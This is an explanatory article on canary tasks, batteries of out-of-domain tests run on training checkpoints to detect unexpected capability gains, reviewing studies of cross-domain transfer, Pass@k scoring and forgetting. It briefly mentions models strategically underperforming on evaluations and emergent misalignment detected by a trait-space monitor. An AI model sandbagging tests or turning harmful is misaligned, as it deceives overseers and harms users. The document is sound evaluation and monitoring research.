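# Out-of-domain canary tasks for detecting unexpected capability gains during narrow training

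## What is a canary task, and what would it have to detect?

A canary task tests a language model on a subject other than the one its developer is training it on. The developer runs the task on copies of the model saved during training to find out whether the model is getting better at something nobody set out to teach it. The name comes from coal mining, where miners kept caged canaries because gas would overcome the birds first. A set of canary tasks is called a battery.

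No standard method of this name exists. Researchers have separately studied how far training in one subject spreads to others, what models forget when they learn something new, whether anyone can predict when an ability will appear, and how to detect a model becoming harmful partway through training. Any judgment about whether a canary battery would work has to combine findings from these areas.

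Suppose a developer is training a model to do better at competition mathematics and saves a copy of it every 100 training steps. The developer tests each copy on mathematics and also on law, chemistry, computer security and planning. After 600 steps, the mathematics score has risen as intended and the law score has slipped a little, but the share of security problems solved has gone from 12% to 19%, even though nothing in the training data concerned security. The developer has to decide whether the seven-point rise is due to chance or is the start of an ability that could help someone break into a hospital's network.

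Experiments roughly like this exist, though their purpose was to study generalisation, not to look for danger. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on code, medicine, law and finance as well. In a longer run, they also tested copies saved partway through. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested their coding, knowledge and planning.

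### Training, checkpoints and scores

Training changes a model's parameters slightly at each step. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters at one point in training. It works as a complete model, so a developer can test it like a finished one.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, and each step makes the model more likely to write text like them. Cheng and colleagues used 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger model for their SFT runs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies problems and a program that checks answers. The model makes its own attempts, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, which used the automatic check to replace the reward model, a second model that scored answers in earlier work. At every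 step of their RLVR runs, Cheng and colleagues drew 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million attempts over 200 steps. A developer can read a set of SFT examples and guess what else the model might learn from them. RLVR produces far too many attempts to read, and the check covers only the answer, so the developer has to find side effects by testing.

The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each try, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and Pass@N is the average of that chance over all the problems. Over many attempts, even a small p can make success likely. Yang (2026) calculates in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that a problem with a 1% chance of being solved per attempt has a 92% chance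 of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, but at 0.01% per attempt the chance is only 2.5%.

A rise in Pass@1 means that the model solves problems more reliably, though it may already have been able to solve them once in a hundred tries. A rise in Pass@N at large N means that the model can now solve problems it almost never solved before. This matters in a field like computer security, where an attacker can often check automatically whether an exploit works and can keep trying after a thousand failures. The two scores do not always move together. Cheng and colleagues most often saw Pass@1 rise while Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, however, their mathematics-trained 14-billion-parameter model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% on Pass@1 and from 34% to 51% on Pass@1024. The 12-billion-parameter model also gained on Pass@1024 but fell on Pass@1, so a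 canary battery that recorded only Pass@1 would have shown a decline and missed the gain.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a higher Pass@1 with a lower Pass@N. Some take this pattern as evidence that RLVR only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. Yang compared nine public RLVR models with their starting models at the usual limits on answer length. The data narrowly supported the pattern in only one model, and no longer did after correction for multiple tests. On new problems with longer answers allowed, two small models showed the pattern and two larger ones did not.

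### Abilities and tendencies

What a model can do (its abilities) differs from what it is inclined to do (its tendencies). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition in which a system has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which more ability always raises the chance of success on a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. In the paper's example, someone choosing between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 does badly if they are reckless or too cautious to take any risk.

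Canary tasks are meant to detect changes in ability, but a test score records only what the model did. A model that refuses to answer security questions scores zero however much it knows, and if mathematics training makes it refuse less often, its score rises with no change in ability. Output format can also affect the score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained heavily on code that would answer a question about a US president and then continue into program code, which made the answer hard to extract. The score fell although the model may have known the answer. A model could also underperform strategically, which ordinary scores do not rule out.

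### The procedure

In the mathematics case, a canary battery would run like this:

1. The developer chooses tasks outside mathematics, including some close to the abilities that would cause concern, and keeps their text out of the training data.
2. Before training, it scores the starting model on every task, more than once, and fixes the prompts, tools and limits on answer length.
3. It writes down the change it expects on each task, and how far a score may stray from that before someone has to act.
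4. At every checkpoint it runs the same battery under the same conditions.
5. It compares each score with the starting model's score and with the written expectation.
6. If a score goes above the expected range, the battery raises an alarm. Whether training then stops depends on the company's own policy.
7. Someone investigates. They try fresh problems, look for leaked answers, check whether the model has merely become more willing, and, if the gain survives all this, run a full dangerous-capability evaluation, a much more thorough test of whether the model could enable severe harm.

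The battery is therefore a quick screen for deciding when to run a more demanding test. Seemingly minor details, such as a limit on answer length, can distort its results. In one of Yang's comparisons, the starting model reached an 8,000-token limit (a token is a word or a piece of one) on 30.6% of its answers, while a mathematics-trained version reached it on only 12.2%. An answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong, so part of the trained model's apparent advantage came from finishing more often.

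Writing down the expected scores is the step a busy team is most likely to skip, but without it the team can't judge whether a gain is unexpected. Once the security score has risen, it is easy to explain why mathematics should help with security. "No change" is a poor default expectation because narrow training often moves scores on other tasks, by amounts that vary with the task. A developer also can't simply copy the expectation from another model. Cheng and colleagues trained their two models on identical mathematics data, and on many off-domain tasks (tasks outside the training subject) the scores moved in opposite directions. A sensible expectation would be a range for each task, based on earlier runs of the same or a very similar model.

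The strictest example of this discipline comes from work on very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) published time-stamped records of every prediction and threshold before the data existed, and reported the predictions that failed. One early rule counted an ability as present once a run reached half of its own maximum score. A single outlier late in training changed that maximum and broke the rule, so Howe switched to fixed thresholds. A canary battery has the same weakness if it defines its alarm relative to anything that training can change.

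The procedure lets a developer write an expectation so wide that no result could fall outside it. A battery built this way would never raise a false alarm, but it would also never detect an unexpected capability gain.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and lead time

Judging a battery requires three measures, because it can do well on any one and still be worthless. Sensitivity is the share of real gains it catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a real gain in which it raises an alarm. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the point when the ability becomes dangerous.

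Howe shows why lead time needs to be measured separately from rank correlation. Across 30 training runs, Howe compared two warning signs for the ability to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. One was an internal component that forms before the ability does, and the other was a drop in the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Both put the runs in nearly the right order, from earliest to latest arrival of the ability, with the same rank correlation of 0.977. But the internal component gave a median of 975 steps' notice, while the loss gave only 50 because it mostly reflected the ability as it arrived.

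Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears, and Howe had to build them, for instance by removing all repetition from the training text. The internal sign raised no false alarms on ten such runs in the first artificial language, but it raised one on all ten in a second language, where the same component was useful for another reason. A low false-alarm rate in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another. The equivalent for a canary battery would be a collection of narrow training runs that everyone agrees left, say, security ability unchanged. Howe argues that no public suite provides such negative cases.

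The closest existing method to a canary battery monitors a tendency rather than a capability. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe a "training-time canary" for emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Every 10 steps, they measured the model's internal activity along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and predicted how often it would give harmful answers. Across 468 checkpoints, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. It was very accurate but rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that turned dangerous, it fired before the change in behaviour four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and afterwards four times.

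All five false alarms in that study came from runs that later turned dangerous. They are errors if counted by checkpoint but early warnings if counted by run, so a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing which unit it uses. Checkpoint spacing also affects lead time. With a test every 100 steps, an ability can be present for 99 steps before the next test.

### Canary strings and regression tests

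A canary string, unlike a canary task, is a unique run of characters that the makers of a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) put in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training data. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to benchmark quality, adds that the string can help show who trained on the data anyway. The safeguard is imperfect. The blog post reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, which also appears in ordinary posts about AI testing. Google instead filters by searching for the benchmark questions themselves, and a reply under the post defends that as the stronger filter.

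A canary battery needs protection from leaking into training data, because a model that has seen the answers will appear to have gained an ability. OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem text for some of the benchmark's programming tasks. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical physics problems, includes a canary string in every item, but its better precaution is generating the test problems from a secret key. If the problems leak, changing the key produces a new set.

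The word has other uses. *CANARY* (2026) is a method for detecting harmful fine-tuning from a model's internal states, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* discusses "canaries", meaning milestones, such as fully autonomous driving, that might warn of much more general AI.

Regression tests are closer in method. Software engineers rerun old tests after each change to make sure that what worked before still works, and model developers do something similar. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 benchmarks to compare models trained on legal or medical data with the versions they started from. After training on legal data, one model with 80 billion parameters gained 0.4% on general knowledge but lost 16.4% on a measure of how well its performance held up across languages. The paper's severity scale, which runs from "None" to "Catastrophic", measures only losses, so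 a model whose chemistry score jumped by 40% would be rated "None".

A developer could turn much of that machinery into a canary battery by watching for gains, but would need a different standard of comparison. The standard for a regression test is obvious: the model should still be able to do whatever it could do before. There is no such rule for gains, so the developer has to decide what to expect.

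An average score can hide both gains and losses. If a model forgets 20 chemistry answers and learns 20 others, its score stays flat. Harmon and colleagues therefore count separately the questions that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and subtract the changes that guessing would produce. By their formula, a model that scores 40% on four-option questions both before and after training would turn 12% of the questions from wrong to right by luck. They also caution that the remaining gains often reflect better elicitation, meaning that it has become easier to get the model to perform well, rather than new knowledge. For a canary battery, that would mean the score taken before training understated what the model could already do.

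## Do gains from training on mathematics or code reach other domains?

Gains from training on mathematics or code often reach other domains, but unevenly. Training on mathematics tends to raise scores on code and multiple-choice science, and training on puzzles tends to raise scores on mathematics. Scores in law, medicine and finance mostly don't change or fall, and agents trained in one simulated environment usually get worse in others. All of these patterns have exceptions. Many of the largest gains also seem to come from a model learning to present its answers properly, which makes it harder to treat a gain as a warning of unexpected capabilities.

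### Eighteen open models

Hu and colleagues made the widest comparison. From 466 reasoning models on Hugging Face, they selected 18 that had been trained with reinforcement learning on publicly disclosed data, and tested each alongside the model it started from. Their 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, Pass@1 rose by 2.87 percentage points on benchmarks in a model's training domain and fell by 3.19 points on benchmarks in other domains.

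These averages poorly predict the result for any one model. Outside their training domains, Fino1-8B, trained on finance, lost 27.89 points, while Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-14B, trained on code, gained 24.34. That spread is far too wide to use as the expected range for a new run.

The off-domain average also combines subjects whose scores changed by different amounts. Four models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points on mathematics and 4.77 on code. Three models trained only on code gained 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics. Across all the models trained on mathematics, code or both, scores on knowledge-intensive tasks fell by an average of 0.27 points.

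Code training surprisingly improved mathematics scores more than code scores, but most of the mathematics gain came from one of the three code-trained models. That model, with 7 billion parameters, gained about 39 points on mathematics, while the other two changed by about +8 and −1. Before training, it solved only 0.5% of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, although its 3-billion-parameter sibling solved 67.3%. The larger model could probably write the programs but gave its answers in a form that the scoring software could not read, and training fixed that. Most of the 4.77-point gain from mathematics to code also comes from a single model, whose MBPP score rose from 20.4% to 80.9%.

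The model with the 24-point off-domain gain is the clearest case. TabFact requires a model to judge whether a statement about a table is true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. This model scored 4.3% on TabFact before training and 64.7% afterwards.

A battery that reports only a pooled average can also miss a gain completely. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by the number of answers scored, so large benchmarks dominate the average. The 7-billion-parameter code model's average off-domain score fell by 23 points (or 39, according to another table in the same paper). Its score on legal questions dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%, but its TabFact score rose by 53 points, from 22.8% to 76.1%.

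### Training on one subject at a time

Existing models differ in their data, algorithms and length of training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training subject. Hu and colleagues therefore trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings, each time on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The mathematics run gained 3.13 points in its own domain and lost 1.81 points in other domains. Both changes were statistically significant, meaning that luck in which problems the model solved would rarely produce changes that large.

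After mathematics training, the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, rose from 17.5% to 20.3%, and the MBPP score rose from 47.4% to 51.4%, so code did not contribute to the off-domain loss. The biggest drop was in finance, from 52.0% to 44.7%. A developer would need the other two runs to interpret that drop. The finance score also fell to 47.2% after code training and 41.4% after knowledge training, so the cause was probably something all three runs shared and not the mathematics.

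The large gain in mathematics from code training did not reappear under these controlled conditions. After code training, scores on three of the four mathematics benchmarks changed by less than two points, and the score on the fourth, a set of school word problems, fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. Training on knowledge-intensive problems significantly improved mathematics scores, even though the model got worse at knowledge-intensive tasks.

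Hu and colleagues conclude that no model trained on a single domain improved significantly off-domain. That holds for their three main runs, but when they repeated the mathematics training on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, off-domain accuracy rose by a statistically significant 1.41 points. The score on medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while the score on the coding benchmark MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems do not teach medicine, so the model presumably knew many of the answers already and had failed to give them in a usable form. Even so, a canary battery would have flagged the 33-point rise in medicine, and someone would have had to work out whether the model had gained medical knowledge or only become better at giving its answers in a usable form.

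### Scores every 100 steps

The same study provides the closest published equivalent to a canary series. Hu and colleagues extended the mathematics training to two passes through the data and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, 12 in all. The in-domain gain grew from 1.74 points at step 100 to 5.26 at step 1,000 and ended at 4.72. The off-domain change was negative at every checkpoint, falling from −0.31 to −1.47. They describe both trends as levelling off after the first pass, at about step 600, but the off-domain change was −0.92 at that point and continued to fall.

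The off-domain loss became statistically significant at step 200, when it was 0.47 points, and the in-domain gain at step 300, when it was 3.19 points. The test could detect a much smaller change off-domain because there were 12 off-domain benchmarks and only four in mathematics.

A trend that builds over hundreds of steps would suit a canary battery because it leaves time to react, but the individual benchmarks were much less orderly. Hu and colleagues give their scores at every half pass through the data. HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, went from 65.2% to 58.5%, 61.0%, 65.9% and 60.4%. The medical exam score was above its starting level at all four points, even though the off-domain average was below its starting level. The medical score fell, however, in the separate single-pass run on the same mathematics data, which appears to have used the same recipe.

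### Which subjects gain most easily

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a training set called Guru that covers six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do). Using 3,000 problems from each domain, they trained Qwen2.5 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on one domain at a time. The models had 7 and 32 billion parameters. They improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but mostly needed training data from logic, simulation and tables to improve at those. Training on other domains also helped much more on easier benchmarks, such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, than on competition-level mathematics and programming.

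The Guru team also ran something close to a canary battery, testing 13 tasks every 10 steps with up to 200 problems per task. They then compared models at the checkpoint with the best average score. This favours positive transfer, because a run that helps other subjects at first and harms them later is scored at its best checkpoint.

Harm did appear late in a separate experiment, in which the Guru team trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on mathematics problems that were either of mixed difficulty or mostly hard. The hard problems produced better mathematics scores, but the best HumanEval score was 73.1%, against 82.3% with the mixed set, and HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. Knowing only that a model was trained on mathematics is therefore not enough to predict its performance in other domains.

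Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar divide between subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested each model on all four. The logic problems concerned knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on these problems raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, while training on any of the other three subjects raised it only to between 26% and 33%. Puzzle scores also improved little after training on other subjects. The MATH-500 score, however, rose after every kind of training, by 25.7 points after mathematics, 24.2 after logic, 20.8 after science and 18.2 after puzzles.

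If training on problems about liars raises a mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics problems does, very little of the rise can come from learning mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did.

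The science results need even more caution. After mathematics training, the model's score on GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues treat this rise as moderate transfer to science, but a score below the guessing rate does not show any new scientific ability.

A model's earlier training also affects how its scores change in other domains. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score was 12.9 points lower than after science training alone. When they reversed the order, it was 2.5 points higher. A developer predicting the effects of a run therefore has to consider the model's earlier training as well as the current data.

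By contrast, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found mathematics the hardest of four domains to improve by training on another, though it was the most useful one to train on. The paper calculated guaranteed levels of performance instead of relying on plain test scores. In nine of the twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain, the guaranteed level was better than the starting model's.

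### The dispute over mathematics and code

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, found that mathematics training improved code and code training improved mathematics, mostly on problems that the starting model already solved fairly often. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the HumanEval scores of two small Qwen models held steady or rose slightly after mathematics training.

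Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about mathematics training in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, finding that it helps with puzzles and hurts code. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 mathematics problems, its average code score fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. But that average covers only two benchmarks. The HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, which would have been reported as a large gain if it were the only code benchmark, while the MBPP score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so a general loss of programming ability is unlikely to explain the drop on MBPP.

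The effect of code training depended on the starting model. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved from 69.0% to 72.0% on MATH-500 after code training, while the base version fell from 56.4% to 50.8%. Li and colleagues read the base model's answers and found that code training had made its output rigid and inconsistent in format, so the scoring software often failed to extract an answer.

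They also measured how much the prompt affects the score. After training the instruct model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, they tested it with the prompt template used in training and with Qwen's usual template. The same trained model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's.

### Learning by imitation and by reinforcement

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that training method predicted transfer better than size or model family. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions.

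Reinforcement learning raised the LiveCodeBench score from 29.7% to 40.6% and the GPQA score from 42.6% to 57.7%, and slightly improved instruction following. SFT on solutions with long reasoning lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 21.9% and the share of instructions followed correctly from 69.2% to 42.3%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics harms performance in other domains less than SFT does, though the gains from reinforcement learning outside mathematics were limited.

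Developers using SFT need to watch for gains as well as losses. The SFT model in Huan and colleagues' experiment also improved on GPQA, to 55.9%, and its score on a set of planning questions rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. The planning score reached 65.4% with reinforcement learning and 69.3% with SFT on shorter solutions. The similar scores from such different training suggest that the starting model could already answer many of the questions but failed to do so in the expected form.

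The advantage of reinforcement learning also varies between models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics made a Gemma model worse on every off-domain task, while a Qwen model improved on some knowledge and planning tasks. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting. Adding code to the mathematics data improved coding performance but did not produce general gains.

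### Agents and tools

All the tests so far score a model's answers to questions. Many of the abilities that worry developers involve acting over many steps, and for these the evidence points mostly to losses. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an agent in one of four text-based environments (an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory) and tested it in the others. Training lasted 150 steps, with a checkpoint every 15, and the team ran each experiment three times.

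Success in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points. In other environments, it fell in 16 of 18 comparisons and rose in the other two by only 1.5 and 0.3 points. Training in the household, for instance, cut success in the shop from 34.4% to 15.2%. Success fell even when the environments were similar. The household and the laboratory call for similar actions, but household training reduced laboratory success from 18.0% to 10.0%, a larger drop than Sokoban training caused (to 13.0%).

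The team could reduce these losses. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training generally improved its results elsewhere, as did an earlier round of SFT on examples from the environments in question. But Sokoban, which the SFT examples left out, then became more vulnerable to forgetting.

Skill with a tool seems to transfer better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models only on mathematics but let them write and run Python code. They then tested the models on other subjects with the same tool. On a test covering many academic subjects, the 7-billion-parameter instruct model, without this training, scored 60.4% without the tool and 52.3% with it. The trained model scored 73.6% with the tool, but it started from the base version, so this is not a strict before-and-after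 comparison. Still, a model that has learned when to run code and how to use the result could plausibly apply that skill to physics as well as mathematics. A canary task without tools would miss such a gain.

### The findings side by side

The table gives the direction of change for the main pairings. "Guru" marks the 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score rose | Score fell, barely moved or was mixed |
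|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Code | Hu and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues (Guru); Liu and colleagues (2025); Huan and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | Li and colleagues; Huan and colleagues, with SFT |
| Mathematics | Science | Cheng and colleagues (Guru); Huan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues, with a code tool; Yang and colleagues, but still below guessing | – |
| Mathematics | Logic and puzzles | Li and colleagues; Yang and colleagues, slightly | Cheng and colleagues (Guru) |
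| Mathematics | Medicine, law and finance | Hu and colleagues, Llama model | Hu and colleagues, Qwen model |
| Code | Mathematics | Hu and colleagues, existing models; Cheng and colleagues (Guru); Liu and colleagues (2025); Li and colleagues, instruct model | Hu and colleagues, controlled run; Li and colleagues, base model |
| Code | Medicine, law and finance | – | Hu and colleagues |
| Science | Mathematics | Cheng and colleagues (Guru); Yang and colleagues | – |
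| Logic and puzzles | Mathematics | Cheng and colleagues (Guru); Li and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | – |
| Logic and puzzles | Code | Cheng and colleagues (Guru) | Li and colleagues |
| Medicine, law and other knowledge | Mathematics | Hu and colleagues | – |
| One agent environment | Other agent environments | – | Liu and colleagues (2026) |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting model. The Guru team, Huan and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all found broad gains when they started with base models, which can often do more than their answers show. Hu and colleagues found small losses in their main runs, which started with a model already trained to imitate a larger model's long reasoning. Tidier answers could improve that model's results less.

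*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples raised its MATH-500 score from 13% to 65%. The paper attributes the gain to transfer rather than to learning the benchmark's answer format, because the training data never used that format. But a model can learn to finish an answer cleanly from almost any data, and the starting score of 13% is suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured about 40% for Qwen3-4B-Base at the first step of training.

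Researchers also disagree about why gains spread between some subjects and not others. Hu and colleagues argue that gains spread between subjects that call for similar reasoning. They had one model solve 1,470 benchmark problems and another label each step with categories such as planning, calculating and checking. The mix of steps in mathematics was closer to that in code (a divergence of 0.18, where zero means identical) than to that in knowledge-intensive subjects (0.29). The Guru team instead suggest that models improve easily from training on other subjects when they saw a lot of the tested subject in their original training. Their results on simulation tasks favour this explanation, because training on code did little to improve models at predicting what code does, even though that ought to resemble programming. Neither team measured how much of each subject the models had originally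 seen.

### Small models and ordinary tests

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 14 billion, and most were Qwen models or derived from them. Hu and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of four models and saw no clear trend with size, but the two versions in one pair also had different starting models. These results are weak evidence of what a much longer training run would do to a leading developer's model.

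The benchmarks also have a limited range. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Hu and colleagues' study solved 2.4% of the Codeforces programming problems before training and none of the problems in a multi-language coding test, so a large gain in ability might barely change its scores. The strongest models may already get every problem right, in which case the benchmark cannot measure any further gain. Hu and colleagues cite a score of 100% for Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

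More seriously, none of these studies tested a dangerous ability such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Their results also don't settle whether such abilities would improve. Hacking requires programming, which often improves after training on other subjects, but it also requires acting over many steps in unfamiliar environments, where Liu and colleagues' agents nearly always got worse.

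## Why do some tasks gain while others lose?

Researchers explain transfer in three main ways. The trained and untrained tasks may share reasoning steps, training may help a model use knowledge it already had, or training may instil general habits such as finishing answers and checking work. All three could be true at once, but each predicts different results on a canary battery. The most complete theory so far treats every answer as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out. A developer can use it to explain why a task gained or lost, but not to predict which will happen.

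### Shared steps, existing knowledge and habits

If gains spread through shared reasoning steps, as Hu and colleagues argue, then mathematics training should improve code and planning first. Law scores should stay flat, so law could serve as a control. The agent results fit this view poorly, because training in a simulated household made agents worse in a laboratory that called for similar actions.

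A model may instead have learned more than its answers show during pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge body of text. Yang and colleagues suspect that mathematics scores rose after every kind of training because Qwen3-4B-Base's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, less science and few logic puzzles, but they did not check the data. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, came closer to testing this explanation by using published checkpoints from the pretraining of the open model OLMo. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%.

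On this account, a canary score taken before training is a poor guide to how far it could rise, and two models with equal scores may need very different expected ranges. But Liu and colleagues argue in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* that reinforcement learning reorganises a model's reasoning and leaves its factual memory largely alone. If so, the score on a canary task that depends on a fact the model never learned should stay flat.

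General habits could raise scores in many subjects at once. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, which raised its score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which prompt a model to reconsider, did not recover the rest.

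The simplest habit that training can change is finishing an answer within the token limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, all trained mainly on mathematics, with their starting models on mathematics and physics. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from finishing more or fewer answers. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. A developer can therefore check a suspicious gain with little effort by giving the starting model more tokens, or the words the trained model usually opens with, and measuring how much of the gap closes.

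Habits can also lower a score. Cheng and colleagues describe a tool-use task requiring five facts about axolotls. The starting Qwen model made one correct call to the tool. After mathematics training, it made the same call but then kept writing, simulated further exchanges and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response wrong.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues build a mathematical model that allows for all three explanations. Given a problem x, the language model picks a strategy z from a fixed library with probability p(z | x), then executes it. Its probability of solving the problem is the sum, over every strategy that works, of the probability of picking that strategy times the probability of executing it correctly. A score can rise because the language model executes a strategy better or because it picks a good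 one more often.

Their main theorem concerns the choice. Suppose training changes how often the model picks each strategy on the training problems x₁, x₂ and so on. For a new problem x′, the theorem gives:

p_after(z | x′) ∝ p_before(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [p_after(z | xᵢ) / p_before(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

The fraction is the factor by which training made strategy z more or less common on training problem i. The exponent cᵢ is the overlap between that problem and the new one, or how similar they are in the model's internal representation. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. A strategy that became more common on the training problems therefore also becomes more common on a new problem, to the extent that the model represents the new problem and the training problems alike.

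A hypothetical model has three strategies: algebra, systematic search and recalling a known rule. It is trained on one mathematics problem that algebra or search can solve but recall can't. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Strategy | Mathematics problem, before and after | Factor | New problem, before | New problem, after (overlap 1) | New problem, after (overlap 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
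| Algebra | 30% → 45% | 1.5 | 20% | 40% | 31% |
| Search | 30% → 45% | 1.5 | 20% | 40% | 31% |
| Recall | 40% → 10% | 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 38% |

For an overlap of 1, multiplying the "before" column by the factors gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15, which scale to 40%, 40% and 20%. Suppose the model carries out a suitable strategy correctly half the time. On a scheduling puzzle that needs search, the model's success rate doubles from 10% to 20%. On a legal question that needs recall, it falls from 30% to 10%. The training and the overlap are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot predict whether the score will rise or fall just from knowing that two subjects are similar.

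Cheng and colleagues also work out where this process ends if training continues indefinitely with almost no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Only the strategies with the most support from training survive, and they keep their original proportions to each other. If S is the set of survivors and V is the set of strategies that work on the new problem, the chance of picking one that works is:

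p_before(strategies in both S and V) / p_before(strategies in S)

In the example, the model uses only algebra and search after training, each 50% of the time. It therefore has a 0.2/0.4 = 50% chance of choosing a suitable strategy for the scheduling puzzle. For the legal question, the chance is zero because training has suppressed every suitable strategy. The model fails however many attempts it gets, even though it has not forgotten the rule.

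A real run stops well short of that limit, but the result on one of Cheng and colleagues' programming problems resembles it. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which a program can do quickly if it sorts the list first. The starting Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow.

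The theory also explains why SFT tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, whereas SFT strengthens only those in the example answers. If the examples in the table had used only algebra, search would have weakened too.

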